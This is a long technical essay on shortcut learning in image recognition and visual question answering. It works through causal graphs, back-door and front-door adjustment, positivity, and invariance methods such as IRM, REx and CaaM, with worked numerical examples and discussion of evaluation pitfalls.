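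Even with newer methods, a test should report separate scores for yes/no, number and "other" questions, because a large overall gain can leave one type almost unchanged. The method in *A Robust Dual-debiasing VQA Model based on Counterfactual Causal Effect* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the estimated influence of the question and of its prefix from a model's predictions. It raised UpDn's overall VQA-CP score from 39.74% to 59.12%, which looks like one of the largest improvements so far, but the score on "other" questions rose only from 46.05% to 46.11%.

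Confirming a small gain also requires several training runs with different random seeds. On GQA-OOD, the standard deviation of tail accuracy between runs was 0.9 points for plain UpDn and 2.3 points for RUBi. The main GQA-OOD test has only 1,063 tail questions, which adds a sampling error of about 1.5 points to any single score. A one-point improvement from a single run on a test of this size is therefore almost no evidence that a method is better.

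Finally, the developer should replace the supposedly causal part of the method with noise and train again. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined HINT and SCR, which train a model to rely on the image regions that people consider important. HINT raised UpDn's VQA-CP score from 40.1% to 48.2% with the regions people chose and to 48.0% with irrelevant ones, so nearly all of the gain was possible without relevant regions. Random regions also helped, even when they changed every epoch. Accuracy on the training data fell by about ten points with the human-chosen regions and by slightly more with the irrelevant ones. The most likely explanation is that training on any of these regions keeps the model from fitting the training answers too closely, which improves its VQA-CP score.

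The right kind of noise depends on the method. For causal attention, an attention module meant to approximate an intervention, the developer could keep all the added layers but fill the stored confounder values with random numbers. If the improvement remains, it came from the extra capacity or the noise, not from the causal adjustment. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses a similar control to study how large vision-language models read diagrams. The researchers overwrite the model's internal states at positions where a small classifier can detect the relevant information, then do the same at randomly chosen positions. They count only the difference in accuracy between the two as evidence that the model uses that information.

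## Stating the causal assumptions and checking what they permit

The right correction for a shortcut depends on how the cue came to predict the label. A developer has to make assumptions about this and can write them down as a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. As Judea Pearl explains in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), the substantive claims are the missing arrows. For example, leaving out an arrow from background to label means assuming that changing only the background would never change the correct label.

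### Open and blocked paths

A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It generally makes those two variables correlated unless it is blocked. Conditioning on a variable, which means comparing only cases with the same value of that variable, can block an open path or open a blocked one.

Conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path in a chain, such as image → features → label, and in a fork, such as background ← scene → animal. In the fork, backgrounds and animals are correlated across all photographs, but not among photographs of one type of scene.

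Conditioning on a collider, a variable that two arrows point into, opens a path that was blocked before. Suppose a website accepts only photographs that show a rare animal or striking scenery, which makes acceptance a collider. The two features may be unrelated among submitted photographs, but an accepted photograph of a common animal must have striking scenery. Adjusting for one more variable can therefore create a spurious correlation as well as remove one.

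### Observing a cue and setting it

P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x in every case. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates the difference with ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. Sales predict crime, but closing every ice cream shop would not reduce crime. Intervening on X removes all arrows into X from the graph and leaves the rest unchanged.

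A small example gives the difference in numbers. Half of all photographs show scene type C = 1 and the other half C = 0, but nobody has recorded which. A cue X appears in 90% of the photographs of type 1 and 10% of those of type 0. The label Y equals 1 with probability 0.8 in type 1 and 0.2 in type 0, whether or not the cue is there. Since 90% of the photographs with the cue are of type 1, and only 10% of those without it, observation gives

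P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Now suppose someone edits the cue into every photograph. Half of them are still of type 1, so the probability of the label is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Removing the cue from every photograph also gives 0.5. The cue has no effect on the label, even though it would be very useful to a model trained on the unedited photographs.

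### Back-door adjustment

The calculation for the edited photographs used the type of each scene, and it is an instance of back-door adjustment. To derive the general formula, write P* for the probabilities after the intervention has removed the arrows into X:

P(y | do(x)) = P*(y | x)
= Σ_c P*(y | x, c) P*(c | x)
= Σ_c P*(y | x, c) P*(c)
= Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c)

The second line splits the cases by the value of C. The third line holds because C no longer influences X, so knowing X gives no information about C. The last line uses the original probabilities again, because the intervention did not change how common each scene type is or how Y depends on X and C.

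Ordinary conditioning gives a sum that differs only in its weights, Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x), as Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020) stress in *Deconfounded Image Captioning*. In the example, the weights for the photographs with the cue are 0.9 and 0.1 under observation, and 0.5 and 0.5 under intervention.

C can be one variable or several. X must not affect C, and C must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X (a "back-door" path). C need not be the confounder itself, since any recorded variable that blocks the path will do.

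Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use figures for 700 patients to show how an overall comparison can mislead. About 78% of those who took a drug recovered, compared with 83% of those who did not. But most of the people who took it were women, who recovered less often than men. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it, and among women, 73% and 69%. Adjusting for sex gives recovery rates of 83% with the drug and 78% without it, so the drug helps.

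Suppose instead that the same figures described patients grouped by two levels of blood pressure, measured after treatment. The drug may work by changing blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. The unadjusted comparison would then be the right one, and the drug would be harmful. The two cases differ only in the direction of one arrow in the causal graph, even though their numbers are identical.

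### Front-door adjustment

If nobody has recorded a suitable variable, an analyst may still be able to use a mediator, a variable through which X affects Y. In Pearl's example, an unknown gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer, but suppose that smoking itself causes cancer only through tar in the lungs. The analyst can then estimate separately how smoking affects tar and how tar affects cancer.

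The effect of X (smoking) on the mediator Z (tar) needs no adjustment, because the two have no common cause:

P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x)

Tar and cancer do have an open back-door path, tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, but conditioning on smoking blocks it. Back-door adjustment for smoking therefore gives the effect of tar:

P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

Multiplying the two and summing over the values of the mediator gives the front-door formula:

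P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply it to invented data on 800,000 people, half of them smokers. The table gives the share with lung cancer in each group.

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 15% of 380,000 | 10% of 20,000 |
| Non-smokers | 95% of 20,000 | 90% of 380,000 |

Smoking raises the risk of cancer here, even though about 15% of all smokers have cancer, compared with 90% of all non-smokers. Tar raises the risk by five percentage points in both groups. Averaged over smokers and non-smokers, the risk is 55% with tar and 50% without. Since 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have tar, the formula gives a risk of 54.75% if everyone smoked and 50.25% if nobody did.

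The formula is valid under three conditions:

1. The mediator carries the whole effect of X on Y. Smoking must not cause cancer in any other way.
2. Nothing confounds X and the mediator. The gene must not also affect how much tar builds up.
3. X blocks all confounding of the mediator and Y. Polluted air that caused both tar and cancer would break this condition, unless it did so only by making people smoke.

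The survey *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) recommends back-door adjustment if the confounder is available and front-door adjustment otherwise. This rule of thumb is too broad. A hidden confounder can't be adjusted for directly, but there may also be no mediator that meets the three conditions for front-door adjustment, so sometimes neither method works.

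### Why a mediator computed from the input breaks positivity

Both formulas also need positivity, the condition that every combination of values they use can occur in the data. For the front-door formula, *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) requires every value of the mediator to occur both with and without the treatment. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) lists positivity alongside the three conditions on the graph.

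The smoking calculation depended on the 20,000 smokers without tar and the 20,000 non-smokers with it. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, both groups would be empty, and their cancer rates could be anything from 0 to 100%. The risk with tar would then lie between 7.5% and 57.5%, and the risk without it between 45% and 95%. Smoking could do anything from lowering the risk by 87.5 percentage points to raising it by 12.5.

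A neural network creates this situation when the mediator is a fixed function of the input, Z = *h*(X), such as the features its early layers compute from a photograph. The formula requires the probability of the label given one photograph's features and a different photograph. But the second photograph determines its own features, so if they differ from the first one's, the combination has probability zero, and collecting more photographs won't produce it.

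Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use such a mediator in *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*. They argue that positivity holds because P(X, Z) = P(X) P(Z | X) = P(X), which is greater than zero. This is true when Z is the photograph's own features, but the formula also uses pairs in which Z is not that photograph's features.

*Positivity* (2022) lists three ways around the problem: restricting the population to cases in which the combinations occur, estimating a different quantity, or relying on a parametric model. Methods based on neural networks in effect use the third, since a network returns a number for any pair of inputs. For pairs that never occur, however, that number depends on the architecture and training procedure, and there is no data to check it against. Another option is to replace each photograph with a cluster of similar ones, which can occur with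 several different features. But the cluster must block all the confounding that the full photograph blocked, and it may be too coarse to do so.

Back-door adjustment has the same weakness if X is a whole photograph. A picture of a bear on the ground never belongs to the context "sky", so the formula has no range of contexts to average over. The formula makes more sense if X is a single cue, or the object without its surroundings.

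### Three graphs, three corrections

Researchers have proposed quite different graphs for similar errors. The table compares three of them.

| | Arrows | Correction | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Input → selected regions → answer; unobserved common sense → input and answer | Front-door adjustment, which they build into causal attention (CATT) | A mediator that meets the three conditions, and positivity |
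| Wang and colleagues | Image → label; context → image and label | Back-door adjustment over contexts, which their module (CaaM) learns to estimate | Known or estimated contexts, with every class in every context |
| Niu and colleagues | Question → answer; image → answer; question and image → combined knowledge → answer | Subtracting the direct effect of the question (CF-VQA) | No hidden confounder, and a good estimate of the direct effect |

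A correction derived from one causal graph can be useless under another. Adjusting for a confounder doesn't remove an error caused by a direct arrow from question to answer, while subtracting the question's direct effect removes the wrong effect if the error comes from a hidden common cause. Niu and colleagues note that they can omit the do() notation only because they assume no confounder. Even under that assumption, direct effects are hard to estimate. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) warns that listing every relevant mediator is rarely feasible with data as complex as images.

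Yang and colleagues use a simplified graph with unobserved common sense for their derivation, and the front-door conditions hold in that graph. Their more detailed graph adds an arrow from common sense to the objects detected in the image. If attention selects among those objects, common sense affects both the input and the mediator, which breaks the second front-door condition.

Causal graphs also often leave unclear whether they describe the world or the model. Wang and colleagues justify the arrow from context to label by saying that a model will inevitably use the context. That is a claim about a trained network, whereas the arrow from image to label is there because people label images for their content. The graph by Niu and colleagues is easier to interpret because it closely matches the network they build, with one branch for each route to the answer.

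*Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) treats an image's pixels as the cause of the label that human annotators give it. If annotators use only the picture, no confounder links the whole picture to its label, so P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)) and replacing one with the other corrects nothing. The network's mistake is then to rely on the wrong part of the picture, so a useful graph has to treat object and background as separate variables.

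*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) instead assumes that the labels cause the image. Editing a photograph would then never change its label, so P(Y | do(X)) would be the same for every photograph, and a model trained to predict it would be useless for recognition.

The same researchers can propose different graphs. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* treats the pre-training dataset as the confounder, because it shapes both the image features and the words that a model attaches to them. A year later, its three authors helped propose the common-sense graph. *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) combines a direct arrow from image to answer with a confounder and applies back-door adjustment, which by itself deals only with the confounder.

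### Why the training data cannot decide

In the example with the hidden scene type, half of the photographs have the cue, and the probability of the label is 0.74 with the cue and 0.26 without it. The same data would arise if there were no scene types and the cue itself raised the probability of the label from 0.26 to 0.74. Intervening on the cue would then affect the label, whereas it has no effect if the hidden scene type explains the data. Even an infinite training set collected in the same way could not distinguish the two explanations. Pearl uses pairs of models like this to prove that an effect is not identifiable, meaning that the observed data and the graph do not determine it.

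*The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that even an arbitrarily expressive neural network cannot predict the effects of interventions from observational data alone. It also gives an algorithm that determines whether an effect is identifiable and, if so, estimates it, but the user must supply the causal graph.

Without one, an analyst can at best calculate a range. In the example, 37% of all photographs have both the cue and the label. If the cue were added to the half that lack it, the label might apply to none of those photographs or to all of them, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) lies between 0.37 and 0.87. The same reasoning puts P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) between 0.13 and 0.63. Adding the cue could therefore lower the probability of the label by as much as 0.26 or raise it by as much as 0.74. For whole images, *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026)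 finds that the standard way of computing such ranges takes an impractical amount of computation, because it requires listing every way one variable could respond to another.

Data can still rule out some graphs. If the hidden-scene explanation is right, the cue and label would be uncorrelated within each scene type, which could be tested if someone labelled the scene types. If a graph implies that two sets of variables are both suitable for adjustment, adjusting for either set must give the same answer. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell suggest discarding a model that fails this check.

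### What could decide

The easiest evidence to obtain is a record of how the dataset was made. In VQA v2, the workers who answered each question saw both the question and the photograph. If the photograph was clear, little else could have affected the answer, but if it was unclear, the workers may have given the usual answer, which would justify an arrow from common sense to the answer. A developer could test for this by checking whether common answers are more frequent for blurred photographs.

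Comparing several environments gives stronger evidence. Suppose the cue appears equally often in both scene types in a second collection of photographs. If the scene causes the correlation, the cue will no longer predict the label there, but if the cue itself affects the label, the figures will still be 0.74 and 0.26. This test requires environments that differ in how often the cue appears in each scene type.

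A developer can also test a causal graph with edited photographs, which Agarwal and colleagues used to test models. Adding or removing the cue and asking people to label the result tests whether the cue is part of what makes the label correct. Here too, the editing may introduce new cues, as *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) warns.

### When a context cue is worth using

A good model can use context. In the scene example, a model that has only the cue can be right 74% of the time, while one that predicts from P(Y | do(X)) is right half the time. The interventional probability describes what would happen if someone set the cue. When nobody has set it and the photographs come from the same source as before, the ordinary conditional probability predicts better.

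Context should also matter less as direct evidence gets better. Suppose that photographs of the ground show a bird nine times as often as a bear, and that each animal's shape doesn't depend on the background. In a sharp photograph, the shape might favour "bear" by 1,000 to 1, so the odds of a bear are about 111 to 1 after taking the background into account. In a blurred photograph, the shape might favour "bear" by only 2 to 1, so the odds are 4.5 to 1 for a bird. The model with a shortcut goes wrong on the sharp photograph because it gives the background too much weight.

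How far to trust a cue therefore depends on whether its relation to the label will hold where the model is used, and on how much harm the exceptions could do. Wang and colleagues mention a driving system that mistakes a white truck for white clouds. Most white areas high in the picture may well be clouds, but that doesn't justify relying on the cue when an error could make the car hit a truck.

### Whether an approximate graph is good enough

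Defenders of causal corrections can reply that no graph of real photographs will be exact, and that a rough correction may still reduce the error. In the scene example, adjusting for scene labels that contain random mistakes always moves the estimate toward the truth, but fairly accurate labels remove surprisingly little of the bias. The true effect of the cue is zero, and the unadjusted difference is 0.48. Adjustment reduces the difference to 0.40 when 80% of the labels are correct, 0.19 when 95% are, and 0.05 when 99% are.

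An error in the graph can do more damage. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) trained models on photographs of toys with a penalty for features that varied with an irrelevant attribute. Given how the attribute was linked to the label, the right penalty compared only images with the same label. With that penalty, accuracy stayed the same regardless of the penalty's weight. When the penalty ignored the labels, accuracy fell below 40% as its weight increased. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) reversed every arrow in a causal model for generating medical images while keeping the data the same. The model lost its advantage and did only as well as the worse of two alternatives that used no causal directions. This is an extreme test, but a developer who guesses at a graph may do no better than without one.

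The method by Li and colleagues may best support the defence, despite its trouble with positivity. For each batch, it takes a trial training step based on examples from across the dataset, then trains the network to classify well after that step. They tested it on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. The method raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 81.9%, and from 82.1% to 85.3% when both the baseline and the method used stronger image augmentation.

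These gains do not show that the method works by removing confounding. MAML, an older technique that also uses trial steps but was not derived from a causal graph, hardly helped on PACS (79.6%), but it matched the new method on a set of digit benchmarks, where both raised accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5%. Li and colleagues also tried several layers of the network as the mediator and kept the shallowest because it gave the highest accuracy. They suggest that it worked best because it left more parameters in the rest of the network, an explanation that does not involve confounders.

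## Correcting image recognition with context splits and learned attention

Back-door adjustment requires knowing the context of each photograph. A developer with this information can divide the training photographs by context into groups, called splits or environments, and look for a predictor that works equally well in every split.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with cows and camels. Green pasture might appear in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass then predicts "cow" better in one country than in the other, while a cow's shape is the same in both. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data, which erases this difference between the countries.

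### The IRM penalty and two variants

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier would be the best possible one in each split separately. Finding them exactly means solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise an approximation:

Σₑ [ *Rₑ*(Φ) + λ × (d*Rₑ*(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ]

Here *Rₑ*(Φ) is the average error of the predictor Φ in split *e*, and *w* multiplies all its output scores, so changing *w* makes the predictor more or less confident. If its confidence is right for a split, no small change in *w* reduces the error there, so the derivative is zero. If a cue is more reliable in one split than in another, no single level of confidence suits both, and a predictor that uses the cue receives a penalty.

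Their main test, Coloured MNIST, has handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape is right for only 75% of the images. The colour is right for 80% of images in one training split and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test. A predictor that uses only colour does best in training by assuming that colour is right 85% of the time. Its total error over the two splits is 0.85, and its penalty is 0.015 times λ. A predictor that uses only shape has a larger total error, 1.12, but no penalty. When λ is above about 20, the shape predictor therefore has the lower sum of error and penalty.

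Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training splits and 17.1% on the test set. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey versions of the same images, so that it could not learn from colour, scored 73.0% on the test set.

REx, the method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises the variance of the errors across splits. A predictor that relies on colour is penalised because it makes fewer errors in the split where colour is more reliable. Unlike IRM, REx also protects against changes in how common each kind of image is. But it doesn't distinguish a poorly learned split from one that is simply harder. If one split contains blurred photographs, the penalty can make the network do worse on the sharp ones until the errors match.

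Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, train a separate final classifier for each split on top of shared features. They penalise differences between the classifiers' weights and use the average weights at test time. With splits based on the questions' opening words, the method raised accuracy on the "other" questions of VQA-CP from 43.33% to 47.60%, and in-distribution accuracy fell by less than a point. Splits from automatic clustering of the questions gave 46.35%, and random splits gave 43.51%, almost no gain. They conclude that the improvement comes from the information used to make the splits.

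### Missing classes and over-adjustment

Choosing good splits for photographs is difficult because some animals never appear in some contexts, which violates positivity. Suppose one split contains only photographs of the sky, none of which show fish. The best classifier for that split assigns zero probability to "fish", even when a blurred shape looks like one. The best classifier for a split of underwater photographs assigns "fish" a high probability for the same shape. Because the two classifiers disagree, an invariance penalty discourages the model from relying on the shape.

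Wang and colleagues tested existing split-based methods on NICO, a collection of photographs labelled by both object and context. Accuracy was fairly stable with two to four splits but dropped sharply when every context became its own split.

Merging contexts into larger splits makes missing classes less likely but can cause over-adjustment, in which the correction also removes a proper feature. In Wang and colleagues' example, all the birds in the split that contains sky photographs have open wings. Suppose half the photographs in each split show birds, only one bird in ten in the ground split has open wings, and no other animal has wings. A photograph without open wings then never shows a bird in the sky split but shows one 47% of the time in the ground split. The relation between open wings and the label differs between the splits, so the penalty discourages the network from using wings.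 Adjusting for blood pressure in the drug example goes wrong in the same way.

Some of NICO's "context" labels describe the animal rather than its background. They include "on grass" and "in water", but also "flying" for birds, "black" and "brown" for bears, and "spotted" for cows. A network that learns to ignore everything that varies between these contexts may lose information about the animal as well as the background.

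### How CaaM separates object from context

In 2021, Wang and colleagues proposed the causal attention module (CaaM), which needs no context labels. It divides a photograph's features into two sets, one meant for the object and one for the context, and uses the context features to find new splits.

In a convolutional network, an attention module computes a score *z* for each feature *x*. CaaM uses the score twice:

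object feature = sigmoid(*z*) × *x*

context feature = (1 − sigmoid(*z*)) × *x*

The sigmoid function turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 2, for example, sends 88% of the feature to the object set and 12% to the context set. A vision transformer divides a photograph into patches and compares them by attention. In this type of model, CaaM computes the second set of weights by reversing the sign of the scores. If ordinary attention gives a bird a weight of 0.12 and the ground 0.88, the second set gives the bird 0.88 and the ground 0.12.

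Nothing so far ensures that the object ends up in the object set. That depends on training, which minimises the sum of three losses:

1. The error of a classifier that receives both sets of features added together. This keeps the two sets from losing information that predicts the label.
2. The error of a classifier that receives only the object features, plus an invariance penalty across the current splits. This pushes cues whose relation to the label varies out of the object set.
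3. The error of a classifier that receives only the context features. This classifier learns how well the context alone predicts the label.

The paper's main formula shows IRM's penalty in the second loss, but according to the appendix, the module uses Unshuffling's penalty on classifier weights instead.

After this training step, the networks stay fixed while an optimiser moves photographs between splits (usually four) to maximise the IRM loss of the context classifier. This makes the context predict the label as inconsistently as possible across the splits. Training then resumes with the new splits. Wang and colleagues repeat the cycle 5 to 20 times, and at test time they use only the classifier for object features. The first splits come from a network trained in the ordinary way, which they assume has learned some of the shortcuts.

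The earlier set of 1,000 animal images shows why this can work. An optimiser could put the 50 images with a misleading background in their own split. The background would then always predict the right label in one split and the wrong label in the other, while the shape would predict the right label in both. Only a classifier that uses the shape would satisfy the invariance penalty.

The example depends on the shape being a perfect predictor. If the shape were right in only 75% of the images, as on Coloured MNIST, an optimiser could just as easily separate the images where the shape is right from those where it is wrong. The shape would then look as unreliable as the background. Wang and colleagues argue that this can't happen because proper features are invariant across all splits, but that holds only for splits that don't depend on the label and the feature together, and these splits do.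 Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that splitting data on arbitrary variables can destroy the invariance the method is meant to find.

Giving the optimiser only the context features protects CaaM. If the object's features leak into that set, the next round may remove them from the object set. The method therefore assumes that whatever an ordinary network learns most readily is mainly a shortcut, which the data can't confirm. Wang and colleagues don't have to label contexts, but they still need outside information to tell contexts from objects, and this assumption supplies it.

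CaaM also follows back-door adjustment more loosely than its derivation implies. The adjustment formula averages the predictions for different contexts, whereas CaaM adds up the errors across splits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this sum is ordinary training, so the correction has to come from the penalty, which is not in the formula.

### Results on NICO, ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-A

For their main test, Wang and colleagues used ten kinds of animal from NICO, with ten contexts each. The training set contained seven contexts per animal, with all the images from the most common context but only 2% of the images from the rarest. As far as possible, they chose different common contexts for different animals. Each animal's other three contexts appeared only in the test set, where they made up 46% of its photographs.

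They also used ImageNet-9, a set of ordinary photographs in nine broad classes, and ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real photographs that standard classifiers misclassified. One ImageNet-A photograph shows a dragonfly on a yellow metal bracket, which classifiers label "banana". The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet18, a small convolutional network. CBAM is the ordinary attention module on which this version of CaaM is based. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels.

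| | NICO | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 42.61 | 95.00 | 33.67 |
| With CBAM | 42.46 | 94.81 | 34.31 |
| With Mixup | 41.46 | 95.43 | 37.71 |
| IRM, annotated splits | 41.46 | 94.13 | 33.52 |
| REx, annotated splits | 41.15 | 94.15 | 33.18 |
| Unshuffling, annotated splits | 43.00 | 94.71 | 34.41 |
| CaaM, annotated splits | 45.77 | 95.52 | 35.60 |
| CaaM, its own splits | 46.62 | 96.19 | 38.55 |

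CaaM gained four points on NICO and almost five on ImageNet-A without losing accuracy on ImageNet-9, while IRM and REx did worse than ordinary training on all three. But the NICO comparison is not a strong test of annotated splits, because Wang and colleagues made the splits by sorting the photographs by context and cutting the list into equal parts. Each part could therefore combine unrelated contexts and contain few images of some animals. IRM might do better with more carefully chosen splits.

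ReBias, an earlier method, discourages a network from learning what a second network can learn from small patches of the image. It does not use splits. It scored 45.23% on NICO, 1.4 points below CaaM. On ImageNet-A, Mixup alone produced about four fifths of CaaM's gain, although it does not model confounding. But Mixup lowered accuracy on NICO, whereas CaaM improved accuracy on both tests.

The gains were smaller with T2T-ViT7, a small vision transformer. CaaM raised its accuracy from 35.62% to 37.61% on NICO and from 31.28% to 32.38% on ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so a gain of about one point could be partly due to chance.

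### Which parts of CaaM matter

On NICO, replacing the learned splits with random ones reduced CaaM's accuracy with ResNet18 from 46.62% to 43.38%, less than a percentage point above the plain network's. The extra layers and the penalty therefore can't account for most of the gain on their own.

How the splits are made seems to matter less, as long as they contain useful information. CaaM scored 45.77% with annotated splits, and finding its own splits added only 0.85 points. Unshuffling scored 43.00% with the same annotated splits, so most of CaaM's advantage over it on NICO comes from the pair of attentions and their losses. Retraining the network from scratch after each change of splits gave 44.46%, which suggests that what it learns in one round helps in the next.

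Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the strongly attended area lay inside a box drawn around the object. On ImageNet-9, the share was 69.73% with CBAM, 73.61% with Unshuffling and 78.37% with CaaM. On NICO, CaaM raised accuracy by 9.64% in common contexts and 13.37% in rare ones. These must be relative gains, since the overall gain over CBAM was about four percentage points. One would expect a larger gain in rare contexts if the network relied less on background.

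CaaM often fails when a photograph contains several objects. Its attention does not cover the right regions in images of two bears, or of horses and people together. A bounding box around one object can't show whether attention is on the right object among several. Choosing the right object matters more for visual question answering than for these tests.

The comparison leaves out methods that use a different causal approach to avoid splits, such as the front-door method of Li and colleagues. That method groups similar images within each class, but only to estimate an average training step with less computation, and it does not penalize differences between the groups.

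### Limits of invariance penalties

CaaM assumes that a predictor that works equally well in all the training splits will also work elsewhere. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines when this is true, assuming unlimited data from each split. In the paper's model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and *d* others relate to it in ways that vary.

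If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the right predictor when there are more than *d* splits; otherwise, it relies on the varying features. A predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training error than the right one. Coloured MNIST is unusually favourable because it has two training splits and essentially one varying cue. Real photographs have many more cues, such as the season and the camera, and developers rarely have that many useful splits.

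The result for non-linear inputs is worse. There is always a predictor that nearly minimises the IRM objective and almost exactly matches the right one on the training data, but behaves like a model from ordinary training when the test data differ enough. If the test reverses the cues, its accuracy is close to zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove similar results for REx and other variants. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, and IRM did reach 66.9% on Coloured MNIST. But a low penalty on the training splits doesn't guarantee that a model will still work when the cues change.

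Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They always tested on a domain that was absent from training. They gave every method the same number of attempts to find good settings and trained 45,900 networks in all. When they chose settings using data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the features of different domains statistically similar, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point, however they chose the settings.

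Results on Coloured MNIST depended heavily on which data was used to choose the settings. With data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, both close to guessing. With data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM can therefore remove the colour shortcut, but finding the penalty weight that does so may require data from the new conditions.

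Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not test CaaM, REx or Unshuffling, and a change from photographs to cartoons is different from a change of background. They also say their results don't rule out improvements over ordinary training. Their study still gives reason to doubt small gains over a weak baseline, because ordinary training with a larger network, strong image augmentation and a careful search for settings beat the best published results on four collections.

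These results may arise because the penalties make a network worse at the task itself. IRM's drop of almost a point on ImageNet-9 is consistent with this. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes minimising the penalty only among predictors whose ordinary training error is already as low as possible. This remedy can't work for every shortcut. On Coloured MNIST, a predictor has to use colour to reach the lowest training error, so requiring that error preserves the shortcut. The REx paper uses this task to argue that training error sometimes has to rise.

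### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, the method of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), takes less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer and freezes the rest. It relies on the observation that ordinary training often learns the proper features well enough but gives them too little weight. The developer retrains the layer on a small set of images in which cue and label are balanced. If cows and camels each appear equally often on grass and on sand, the background doesn't help the retrained layer tell them apart.

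Retraining one layer requires labels for the cue, but only for the small balanced set. It is also a useful baseline for CaaM. If it achieves most of CaaM's improvement, the network had already learned to recognise the object, and there is little need for a second attention and repeated re-splitting. Wang and colleagues did not include this comparison because the retraining method appeared a year later.

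Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group, such as images that lack the usual cue, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A new last layer can only reweight the features that the network provides. If the shortcut kept the proper feature from developing, as in the theory of networks that learn the easy cue first, retraining on a balanced set can't supply that feature. The last layer also can't fully separate object from background if earlier layers have mixed them in the same features.

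### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Balancing a training set removes only the cues that the developer thought to balance. Suppose that the 1,000 animal images contain a second cue, such as a fence, which agrees with the label in 900 of them, independently of the background. Once a network has learned the background, the pull towards the fence is 76 on the scale used earlier, compared with 95 for the shape. If the developer balances the backgrounds before training, the network can no longer reduce its errors by using the background. The initial pull towards the fence is then 400, more than five times as strong, and the pull towards the shape is 500. If a fence is easier to detect than an animal's shape, the network will probably learn the fence first.

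The correction has still helped in this example, because the pull towards the shape has grown by the same factor. But the network would score perfectly on a test that changes only the background, even if it had merely switched to relying on the fence. The developer needs a separate test for each plausible cue, and should check each score as well as the average.

Learned-Mixin may have made UpDn rely more on other shortcuts, since on VQA-VS it improved the model's accuracy on some of the shifted sets and lowered it on others. But in-distribution accuracy fell too, so the model may instead have become worse overall.

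CaaM could handle several cues, since each round can produce splits based on a different one. Its published tests don't show whether it does, because they measure overall accuracy on new combinations of animal and context. That accuracy would rise even if the network used the background less but some other cue slightly more.

### Pretrained vision models

CaaM's scores are now mainly of historical interest. ResNet18 and T2T-ViT7 have about 11 million and 4 million parameters, and the transformer was apparently trained on NICO from scratch. Developers today usually start from a much larger model pretrained on images of most kinds of animal in many settings. Such a model may need less correction, and CaaM's gains on small networks are poor evidence of how much it would improve a larger one.

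Pretrained models still use shortcuts. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, where photographs of freight cars often show graffiti. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to break the network's internal activity into simpler features that people can often interpret, then traces which features led to each answer. The main features behind the answer "freight car" were a container, wheels and graffiti.

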